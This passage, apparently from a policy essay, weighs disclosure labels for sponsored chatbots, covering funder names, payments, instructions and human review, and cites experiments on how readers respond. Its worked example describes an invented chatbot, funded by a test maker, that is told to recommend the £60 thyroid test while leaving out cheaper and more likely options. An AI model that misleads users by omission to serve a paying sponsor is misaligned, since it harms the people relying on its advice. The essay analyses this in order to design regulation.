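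| Whether a person checked | Partly, from records | A token check | Somewhat |

The case is strongest for labels that name the person or organisation responsible. The name is easy to check, and even people who ignore it at first can use it later to find out whom to complain to. Readers learn little from the name if they have never heard of the organisation, as with Global Times. A rule should therefore also require the name of whoever controls the organisation, as the EU's political advertising regulation does. A criminal could still give a false name, but a company that wants to stay within the law would find it harder to hide behind a friendly-sounding foundation.

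Payment is almost as easy to check, since both sides keep records. But a company that runs its own chatbot pays nobody to publish its messages, so "paid for by" has to cover funding for the system too. A charity might truthfully state that it runs a chatbot that a manufacturer funds.

Readers respond most to the stated aim, since disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. But the aim is also the easiest fact to fake, so requiring it could reduce honest deployers' influence without reducing that of dishonest ones. A false aim might not win much trust, because many participants in the campaign experiment did not remember a harmless aim as harmless.

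A better rule would require companies to disclose their chatbots' instructions, or a fair summary of them, rather than their aims. A regulator can demand the instructions to check whether a company told its chatbot to recommend its own product. The company could still get round this by training the model to favour the product, or by writing "help people find a suitable test" when it sells the only test on the list. Testing the chatbot with many questions would expose some of these workarounds.

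A deployer's gain is easier to verify when it is a commission or a sale than when it is a vote. The coin-jar experiment suggests that people need to know more than whether a conflict of interest exists, because they don't know how much to discount the advice. An amount such as "£35 per sale" shows them roughly how strong the temptation is, although the findings on reviews suggest that readers don't distinguish finely between kinds of payment. Telling people how to get an independent answer may help more.

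Readers care whether a human has checked a message, but senders have an obvious motive to exaggerate the checking. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, the detailed notices stated that human journalists had reviewed the articles. The outlet was fictional and had no journalists, and participants had no way of finding out. A named reviewer and a date would be harder to invent. Even an honest check can be superficial, for example if one nurse has to approve 500 texts an hour. Nobody can check a live chatbot's replies before users see them, so an honest notice would have to disclose that.

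Requiring labels to name the sponsor, purpose or person responsible has one benefit that doesn't depend on readers. Today, a company that doesn't disclose its funder may not be breaking any rule. If a label has to name the funder, the company must either do so or make a statement that a regulator can prove false.

### One chatbot under three labels

Suppose an invented company called Corvane, which sells a £60 home thyroid test, pays for a free chatbot on a British health website. Someone who is always tired asks the chatbot what could be wrong. It correctly answers that tiredness can be a sign of an underactive thyroid, and recommends the test. It leaves out that many other causes of tiredness are more common and that a family doctor can order a thyroid test for free.

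The chatbot could carry any of these labels:

1. "You are talking to an AI, which can make mistakes."
2. "Corvane, which makes home thyroid tests, pays for this chatbot."
3. "Corvane pays for this chatbot, earns £35 on each test and has told the chatbot to recommend it to people who are tired. Nobody checks individual replies. Your doctor can order a thyroid test for free."

The first label makes the user doubt the facts. If she looks up whether tiredness can be a sign of thyroid trouble, she finds that it can, and she may trust the chatbot more than before. The problem is what the chatbot left out, and the label doesn't prompt her to look for that.

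Some invented numbers show how much each label should change her mind. Suppose 5% of tired users need a thyroid test. An honest chatbot would recommend one to 90% of those who need it and 10% of those who don't. Corvane's chatbot recommends it to everyone who needs it and 80% of those who don't. A user who assumes that the chatbot is honest should put her chance of needing the test at (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32%. These are the results for users who reason correctly from what they believe:

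| What the user sees | What she believes | Her chance of needing the test |
|---|---|---|
| No label | The chatbot is honest | 32% |
| Label 1 | It is honest but gives the wrong advice one time in ten | 19% |
| Label 2 | There is a 50% chance that it pushes the test | 10% |
| Label 3 | It pushes the test | 6% |

The true figure is 6%, so she learns almost nothing from the recommendation. The AI label lowers her estimate but leaves it three times too high, because she expects the AI to make random mistakes when it keeps making the same profitable one. Learning the funder's name brings her estimate closer to 6%, and seeing the instructions makes it correct.

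Real users would do worse than this. Some would miss the label, and others would discount the advice too little, as the estimators did. Others would overreact and decide that they can't have thyroid trouble because a company suggested it, although the recommendation doesn't make thyroid trouble any less likely than the original 5%. Corvane might also respond to the second label by having the chatbot recommend the test to everyone. The recommendation would then carry no information, and a user's chance of thyroid trouble would be 5%, but a user who still thought there was an even chance of honest advice would believe it was 10%.

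Corvane could weaken the second label by paying through a "Thyroid Awareness Fund". The third is harder to evade because it includes a sales margin and an instruction that a regulator could ask to see. But it is long, and many readers would miss details hidden behind an icon. In the second experiment by Trusting News, only 44% of people noticed a disclosure that appeared when they hovered over it, compared with more than 80% for one beside or below the article.

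The most important information could instead appear with the recommendation: "Corvane runs this chatbot and earns £35 if you buy this test. Your doctor can order one for free." The rest could be one tap away. In the studies that Eisend and colleagues combined, disclosures lowered credibility much more when they came after the sponsored content (a correlation of −0.423) than when they came earlier (−0.014). If a public health agency ran the chatbot, the disclosure would be "The agency earns nothing from this test", but the AI label would be the same for both operators.
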